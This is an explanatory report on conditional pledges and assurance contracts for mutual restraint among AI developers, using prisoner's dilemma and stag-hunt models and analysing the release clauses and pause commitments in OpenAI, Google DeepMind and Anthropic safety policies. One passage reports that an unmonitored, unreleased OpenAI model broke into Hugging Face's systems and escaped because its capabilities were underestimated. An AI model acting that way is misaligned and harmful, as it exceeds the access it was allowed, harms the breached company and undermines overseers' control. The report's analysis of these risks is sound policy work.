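# Conditional Pledges and Assurance Contracts for Mutual Restraint among AI Developers

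## Why a developer would hold back only if its rivals do

Frontier developers are companies that build AI systems at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sometimes practise restraint for safety reasons, by withholding a finished model from release or by delaying a model's training or internal use. A developer makes a unilateral pledge when it promises restraint whatever its competitors do. In a conditional pledge, the promise depends on some condition, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of capability or rival developers also holding back. An assurance contract is a more formal agreement that binds its signers only once a set number of them have signed.

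Interest in such conditions comes from competition. A developer that holds back loses time, revenue and perhaps its leading position, but shares most of the added safety with everyone else. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, describes how each company can slow itself but not the others, so one that pauses alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. Whether a conditional promise helps depends on what each company would do if it were sure its rivals would hold back.

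### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a powerful model with unsolved safety problems. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to release its model or hold it back. A higher score means a better outcome for the firm. If both release, they split the market under a shared risk of accident, and each scores 2. If both hold back until they have fixed the problems, each scores 3. If only one releases, it takes the market and scores 4, and the firm that waited scores 0.

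If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both release and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firm that would score 4 is a free rider, because it gains from the other's restraint without holding back itself.

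With the other payoffs unchanged, releasing alone could bring only 2.5, perhaps because customers and regulators turn on the one firm that went ahead, or because an accident would ruin that firm along with everyone else.

| | First game: A's score, B's score | Second game: A's score, B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A releases alone | 4, 0 | 2.5, 0 |
| B releases alone | 0, 4 | 0, 2.5 |
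| Both release | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, which gives it 3 rather than 2.5. If B releases, A still does better by releasing, which gives it 2 rather than 0. A's best choice is therefore to match B's. Both firms holding back and both releasing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. This is called an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each.

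Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A then earns an average of 3p by holding back and 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, by releasing, so holding back is better only when p is above 0.8. In the first game, holding back also earns 3p, but releasing earns 2 + 2p, so p would have to be greater than 2 for holding back to be better. Since a probability can't exceed 1, A would release even if it were certain that B would hold back.

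### What a promise can do in each game

In the assurance game, a promise is enough for both developers to hold back, provided it is believed. If B announces that it will hold back, and A thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that B means it, A holds back too. B expects this, so it has no reason to break its word.

In the prisoner's dilemma the same announcement achieves nothing, because if B holds back, A does best by releasing and collecting 4. The pledge needs a penalty. If a firm that releases while the other holds back must forfeit more than 1 point, releasing alone is worth less than 3 and the game becomes an assurance game. (A forfeit of 1.5 produces the second column of the table.) "Both release" is still a stable outcome, so the firms also need confidence in each other. A forfeit of more than 2 points for any release would remove that outcome, but a firm that accepted such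 a forfeit alone would again be making a unilateral pledge, and would score 0 if its rival released.

Assurance games also differ considerably in how much trust they require. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In its illustration, each side gets 10 from joint restraint, 1 from a joint race, 2 from racing alone and 0 from abstaining alone. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. In the two-firm example above, the threshold was four in five. Knowing that developers are in an assurance game is therefore of little use without also knowing roughly how much each stands to lose by trusting wrongly.

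Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work this out in general form. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote it. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which includes being willing to delay a release. Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for both defecting. Cooperation is rational when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Five things help:

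- high trust (a larger p)
- shared upside (a larger a)
- low exposure (a less painful b)
- low advantage (a smaller c)
- shared downside (a worse d)

In the assurance game above, raising the score of the firm left waiting from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence A needs from 80 to 67 percent. Lowering each firm's score for a joint release from 2 to 1 has the same effect.

Trust, exposure and shared downside cannot make mutual restraint stable in the first game, because stability there requires only that a be at least as large as c, and none of these factors enters into that comparison. As a result, Askell and colleagues note, every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but only some adjustments that solve a stag hunt also solve a prisoner's dilemma.

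### Which game AI developers are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing alone. The article called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the description fits both games equally well, since a firm that waits alone loses in both.

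The games differ in what a firm would do if it knew that the others had stopped. Two chief executives were asked nearly that question in January 2026, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports their answers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked if he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer it. Taken at face value, these preferences fit an assurance game. But neither answer was binding, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) recounts a June 2026 report in which Anthropic itself described what sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. The report envisaged several labs stopping under the same conditions, but called the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous because whoever continued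 could inherit the lead.

#### Gains from being first

The argument that developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they gain by being first. An early developer can lock in customers and get scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. Askell and colleagues assume a first-mover advantage in their analysis, but they acknowledge that latecomers can also do better, because latecomers copy the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules.

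*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how much competition for the prize can raise the risk of disaster, even when every competitor knows the danger. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity e measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

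If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each such win is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. With n teams, the cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because the team would have won one time in n anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, they choose full safety. These results concern skimping on precautions rather than withholding or delaying a model, but the trade-off is the same.

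Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also tries to estimate the effect of the prize, here on the speed of development. He models three labs as they move from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk. This last figure is somewhat doubtful because the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes labs race at the speed he has assumed. The prize therefore accounts for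 everything that his other factors do not. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the share falls to 69 percent.

#### Losses that everyone shares

A firm racing for the prize also risks causing an accident large enough to hurt itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends all their profits. If that risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, it is stable for both firms to pace themselves, but not to race perpetually. In between, the firms are again in an assurance game, where both outcomes are stable.

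In one of their examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. Its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do next. If the rival would keep pace with it, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival would race on regardless, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, only about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start.

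In the low-risk range, both firms earn more if both race than if both hold back, so neither gains from a mutual promise of restraint, however much a disaster would harm the public. Game theorists call this deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that is a deadlock in a single round, where two players who both cut corners earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each. Over a whole race, players who are always careful earn 59 each, while players who always cut corners earn 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding an accident. Joint caution therefore earns more once the risk of an accident exceeds about 13 percent. Cutting corners is still the better choice in any one round, so the higher risk turns the deadlock into a dilemma.

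#### Different estimates of the risk

In all these models, the outcome depends on how large the firms believe the danger to be, and real firms disagree about that. Suppose A values releasing alone at 2.5 because it takes the accident risk seriously, while B values it at 4 because it thinks the risk is slight. A is then in an assurance game, while B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will release no matter what A does. A can predict this, so it releases too, although it would have kept a promise to hold back if B had also kept it. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that a less cautious company sees less harm in failing to reciprocate, so a more cautious one expects it not to reciprocate.

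A firm's position in the race also matters. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models states rather than firms, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a range of cases in which the leader prefers to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while stopping at once and racing to the end are both possible when trust is moderate. Even without that suspicion, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. Racing forever can be self-sustaining if the rival learns too late to respond in time. If the news arrives fast enough, though still with some delay, the race always ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second, which is a milder form of free riding.

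The models reach different conclusions about information because they differ on whether developers can react to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. In the two-team case above, full knowledge of capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Their teams choose once and cannot react, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Firms that can see a rival speed up and respond can deter cheating. Real developers act repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result.

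Outsiders cannot observe a company's payoffs, and the company itself may be unsure of them. A mechanism designed for a prisoner's dilemma will also work in an assurance game, where each company prefers to hold back if its rivals do, but a bare exchange of promises will fail if the game is actually a prisoner's dilemma.

### Conditions on a model and conditions on a rival

A pledge can carry two different conditions. A capability condition depends on what a model can do. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, OpenAI's policy included a commitment to "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds. Such an if-then commitment specifies when a developer must hold back, but it doesn't protect the developer from competition. Once the model reaches the threshold, the developer must hold back even if everyone else releases, and so risks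 the score of 0.

A rival condition makes a developer's commitment depend on what other developers do. Under a rival-conditional pledge, a developer holds back only if named rivals, or enough of them, hold back too. This limits its risk of losing ground to rivals but doesn't specify when restraint is needed. A rival condition can also loosen a duty. For example, a release clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones.

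Many proposals combine the two. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a scheme in which one outside auditor tests every participating developer's models for dangerous capabilities. Each developer would pause certain research and development if its own model failed, and also if another developer's did. (The paper warns that such a cross-commitment may resemble an agreement to restrict output, a matter for antitrust law.)

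A conditional pledge or assurance contract needs five parts to work, whatever its conditions. Suppose developer A pledges that, if its main rivals promise the same, it will not begin training any model above a certain capability for six months.

- The condition is the fact that brings the duty into force, here the rivals' promises together with a model's expected capability.
- The threshold says how much of that fact is enough: which test score counts as dangerous, and whether three rivals out of five will do or all five must join.
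- The penalty is what A loses by training anyway. In the first game it had to exceed the 1 point that cheating gained. Lost reputation may cover that, or A may have to lodge money.
- The adjudicator decides whether the model has passed the line and whether anyone has cheated. If A decides for itself, its rivals have only its word. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a contract that puts the stop in an outsider's hands.
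- The exit terms say when the duty ends.

Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals for limiting AI development envisage an end to the limits, because permanent ones would give up the technology's benefits. For a company, it is more urgent to be able to leave when a rival breaks its promise. If developer A can leave the day that developer B cheats, A risks much less by signing and so needs less confidence in B. But if mere suspicion is enough to permit leaving, a false rumour about one developer could release all the others.

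## Conditional clauses in developers' own safety policies

Most frontier developers have published safety policies that include conditions tied to model capabilities. These are usually if-then commitments. In Karnofsky's (2024) summary, once a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment if it needs more time to build them. An earlier primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, presents these commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks, such as models helping people make biological weapons, without slowing development unnecessarily.

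The commitment works in four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, along with the safeguards it would call for.
2. It tests each new model for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability, the developer applies the safeguards.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back until they are.

These policies call for restraint only at the fourth step. A developer whose safety work keeps up with its models never has to wait, so the promise is easy to make early on. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, reports that twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025.

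### A threshold put to use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, which can delay training and internal use.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with tools but without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

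OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can determine whether the model has crossed it or ask for deeper testing. The group also recommends what to do next. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and a board committee oversees it, so the company itself judges whether it must hold back.

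The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond at that level. Read literally, the clause lets development resume once OpenAI has written the standard down, although another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

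In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this as one of two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The other is that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

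Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that after the breach OpenAI paused work on Astra, paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 percent extra computing. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI released a Critical-rated model to a small group of vetted customers.

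An if-then commitment can coincide with costly restraint, even when rivals have promised nothing. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused, because the Hugging Face break-in would have put pressure on OpenAI anyway. The break-in also exposed a weakness in the testing step. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that underestimates a model's capabilities never reaches the steps that would require it to act.

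Anthropic has had similar trouble with testing. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). An if-then commitment can therefore be less mechanical than it looks on paper, because the people who judge whether its condition has been met may work for the company that would bear the burden of meeting it.

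In its April 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. That update was late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework and that Astra might already be at the threshold. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run, and reported that a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new safety reviews and the decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by then, so the April 2025 version remains the source for its clause on rivals.

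### Clauses that loosen a duty when a rival goes ahead

That clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk" and applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

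Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The critics were responding to a one-sentence version that is considerably less strict than the full text. It said that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so a careless rival could slightly lower the standard OpenAI's safeguards must meet, even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

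Google DeepMind's clause is broader and vaguer than OpenAI's. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little for society unless every relevant developer applies them. Google DeepMind's own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed act by a rival, whereas general inaction by others might be enough under Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's clause also sets no minimum that the company must still meet if it decides to do less.

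#### Do release clauses invite a race?

The argument against these clauses is that if every developer may relax its commitments when another does, one careless firm can release all the others, and each can blame another firm.

But a release clause can also deter the careless firm. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where each firm scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both release, and a firm that releases alone scores 4. If A has promised to hold back whatever happens, B can release and keep its 4. If A's promise has a release clause, A will follow, and B gets its 4 only until A catches up. Let t be the share of the relevant period that B has the market to itself. B's average score is 4t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + 2t, which beats the 3 from joint restraint only if t is more than one half, so the clause deters B if A can catch up in less than half the period.

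This argument works only if B expects A to respond and would mind the response. OpenAI's clause meets neither condition well. It allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards but does not commit it to doing so, and OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, which lengthens t. The only response it permits is weaker safeguards, which may do the rival very little harm. The clause is therefore probably a weak deterrent. Its main effect is to protect OpenAI from being left with the score of 0.

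The conditions do limit how far a race could go. Suppose two careful developers both have OpenAI's clause and safeguards rated 8 out of 10. Neither can lower its safeguards first, because the other's are comparable. If a third firm releases a model with safeguards rated 3, both may drop to just above 3. The clause sets no minimum of its own, so the limit depends on the least careful capable developer and could be very low.

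The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but each firm applies it to its own decision. If five firms each raise the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, each might call its own share negligible, even though together they have added nearly five points.

Anthropic's policy had a release clause, but Anthropic rewrote the policy anyway. This is evidence against a defence of release clauses that is reasonable in principle. Defenders could argue that a company under enough competitive pressure will rewrite a policy that has no exit, and that a clause requiring public acknowledgement and a minimum level of protection is better than a rewrite.

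### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and each higher level required stricter safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the policy's central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. The pledge was unilateral and covered training as well as release.

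The early versions of the policy reserved some freedom to loosen commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones, so the duty to pause was not quite as absolute as many readers thought.

The policy then changed in several ways that stopped short of dropping the pause. Anthropic's changelog records them:

- Version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. One capability, a model's ability to replicate itself and survive on its own, stopped triggering stricter safeguards automatically. It now called for further evaluation and for faster preparation of stronger safeguards.
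- Version 2.1 (March 2025) dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one.
- Version 2.2 (May 2025) took two groups of insiders, the sophisticated and the state-compromised, out of the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

Anthropic had respectable reasons for each of these changes. It found, for example, that the three-month cycle led its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. It also admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Still, a rival watching these changes would have learned that Anthropic could revise its terms as it approached the thresholds.

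Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet. It explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

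Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, argues in its introduction that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. In the company's view, if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore uses separate columns of a table for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and for measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. The company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide measures. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

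This is the assurance problem described in the previous section, and the account of the incentives is sound. But according to the same introduction, the feared situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew the promise before any pause had caused it to lose ground, even though the existing exit clause would have let it loosen its terms if the danger became real. The change may also make its later promises less valuable, since rivals now know that it withdrew an earlier one when keeping it began to look disadvantageous.

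Anthropic's best defence of the new version is probably that it is candid. A promise that a company expects to break is worse than none, because others may rely on it. The new version also adds published risk reports and public goals for safety work, which a company can carry out whatever its rivals do. These additions make Anthropic's conduct easier to see but don't oblige it to stop development.

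### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on rivals. Two of them can require delay, but only for "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI-driven research is doubling the pace of AI progress. For example, if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would make it grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

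Under one commitment, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Waiting uses up that lead, so a company six months ahead would have to delay for at most about six months, even if the safety problem took longer to solve.

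Another clause in Anthropic's policy applies if the company has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying development and deployment if necessary.

Under the remaining commitment, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

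The two commitments that can require delay leave an important gap between them. Suppose Anthropic is level with three competitors, and two of them are careful while the third is not. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful. One careless developer is enough to create this situation, which is close to the one the policy describes as likely.

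The appendix adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause. That freedom gives rivals no assurance, since every company already has it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve. Anthropic must then publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this procedure does not require Anthropic to stay more protective than a careless rival.

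### Permission to relax and a duty to stop

The clause "we may relax if a rival goes ahead" gives a developer permission in one situation and covers no others. It does not require the developer to hold back if the rival does, so any such duty must come from elsewhere in the policy. In contrast, "we will stop if our rivals stop" creates a duty that takes effect once the rivals stop.

Once a release clause is attached to a real duty, the two become much more similar. They then differ only in what happens when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

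| What A knows about B | Duty with no clause on rivals | Duty with a release clause | Rival-conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is holding back | A must hold back | A must hold back | A must hold back |
| A cannot tell | A must hold back | A must hold back | A may go ahead |
| B has gone ahead | A must hold back | A may relax | A may go ahead |

The middle row matters most in practice because companies keep their training runs and internal models secret. OpenAI can relax its commitment only after confirming that a rival went ahead, so it remains bound while it is unsure. Anthropic has to match its competitors' care only if it has strong evidence of that care, so the same uncertainty releases it from the obligation. Anthropic warns in its appendix that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

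Version 3.0 therefore shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic could already relax its restraint if rivals were shown to be careless, but now its restraint depends on evidence that they are careful. A rival that wants Anthropic to show restraint can respond by making its own safety work easy to check, and Anthropic states that it hopes rivals will do this. However, no competitor is obliged to provide such evidence, and Anthropic's appendix doesn't specify how much would be enough.

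### OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This clause works in the opposite direction from a release clause. According to the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

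A release clause allows a developer to do less when a rival advances, whereas the Charter requires it to stop competing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity between teams drives them to cut corners. The Charter's promise also addresses that enmity, because a company that sincerely planned to help the winner would have much less reason to hurry.

The trigger is weak because OpenAI itself would decide whether a competitor shared its values, took safety seriously and was within two years of success. It would have to concede all three points when it had the most to lose by doing so. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause, so a rival could not safely plan around it.

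### How well companies have kept voluntary commitments

Two sets of promises to governments offer some evidence on whether developers keep their word. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, an overlapping group promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed this second promise, which made no exception for cases where rivals were careless. Anthropic's current position that it can't commit alone to the measures that would keep risk low across the industry is hard to reconcile with that promise.

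Companies have reported on their own progress. OpenAI (2025), for instance, issued an update before the Paris summit that presented the Preparedness Framework as part of its response. Independent scoring is less favorable.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero.

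In 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear capability threshold for pausing development.

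The White House study measured disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing would score zero. SaferAI graded written policies against a demanding ideal, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. Neither study could observe whether a developer will give up a lead when its policy requires it, which is what matters most for mutual restraint. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are more informative on that point than any score, but they show only one company's conduct over a few months.

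California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with modest fines of up to $1 million per violation. But OpenAI's designated framework under the Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is separate from its voluntary policy, and Anthropic likewise handles such requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can still amend that voluntary policy with its board's approval, and need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

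## How a pledge of the form "I will if you will" works

Suppose developers A and B each promise to withhold a finished model if the other does the same. They keep their promises if both withhold, but also if both release, because neither has to withhold if the other releases. The promises therefore don't determine which outcome occurs.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out this ambiguity in the prisoner's dilemma and shows that some other pairs of conditional promises can't both be kept. If A promises to do what B does, and B promises to do the opposite of what A does, any outcome breaks one of the promises. Two shops have the same problem if each advertises that it will undercut any competitor's price by $50, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

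A pledge of this kind therefore needs a further rule that settles on one outcome.

### Letting one firm go first

The simplest rule is for A to withhold its model first and for B to withhold its own in response. B's promise then depends on something A has already done, so it is no longer circular.

Whether B keeps the promise depends on the game. In the two-firm assurance game described earlier, B scores 3 by following A and 2.5 by releasing, so B keeps its promise and A can safely go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B scores 4 by releasing. A foresees this and releases as well, which leaves both with 2. Going first works in the dilemma only if B can't break its promise, in which case A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by releasing.

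Firms can also limit the risk of going first by moving in small steps. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) suggest in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* that small incremental commitments help protect people from giving more than the rest of their group. If developers A and B agreed to delay training for six months, one month at a time, A would lose about a month before it found out that B had kept training. But in the sixth month B would have no future cooperation to lose, so in a prisoner's dilemma it would cheat then, which would also weaken A's reason to wait through the fifth. Small steps are also less useful for withholding a finished model, because a single release can end the arrangement.

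### Conditioning on the other firm's promise

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way for both sides to commit at the same time. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

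The standard example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If both developers submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma, both withhold their models and score 3. If B changes its program to release its model anyway, the two programs no longer match, so A's program also releases and B gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got by releasing alone. This avoids circularity because each program checks the other's text, which already exists, rather than the other's action, which depends on its own action.

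However, the test for identical programs is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. Two companies would have the same difficulty if their promises had to match word for word.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a more robust program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but each level has a probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Each level above copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 5 percent, the chain has 20 levels on average. Against a rival that always releases, the program cooperates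 5 percent of the time, so the rival averages 2.1 points, well below the 3 it would get from joint restraint.

Programs like these make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. Any stable outcome of the original game can still occur, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), because players can submit programs that ignore their input. If both developers submit a program that always releases, neither gains by changing its own.

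#### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues extend this approach from programs to any "commitment device", such as a contract or an agent with fixed instructions. A device must respond to the other side's device, not to the resulting action. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and fights everyone else. The lawyers know each other's type. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

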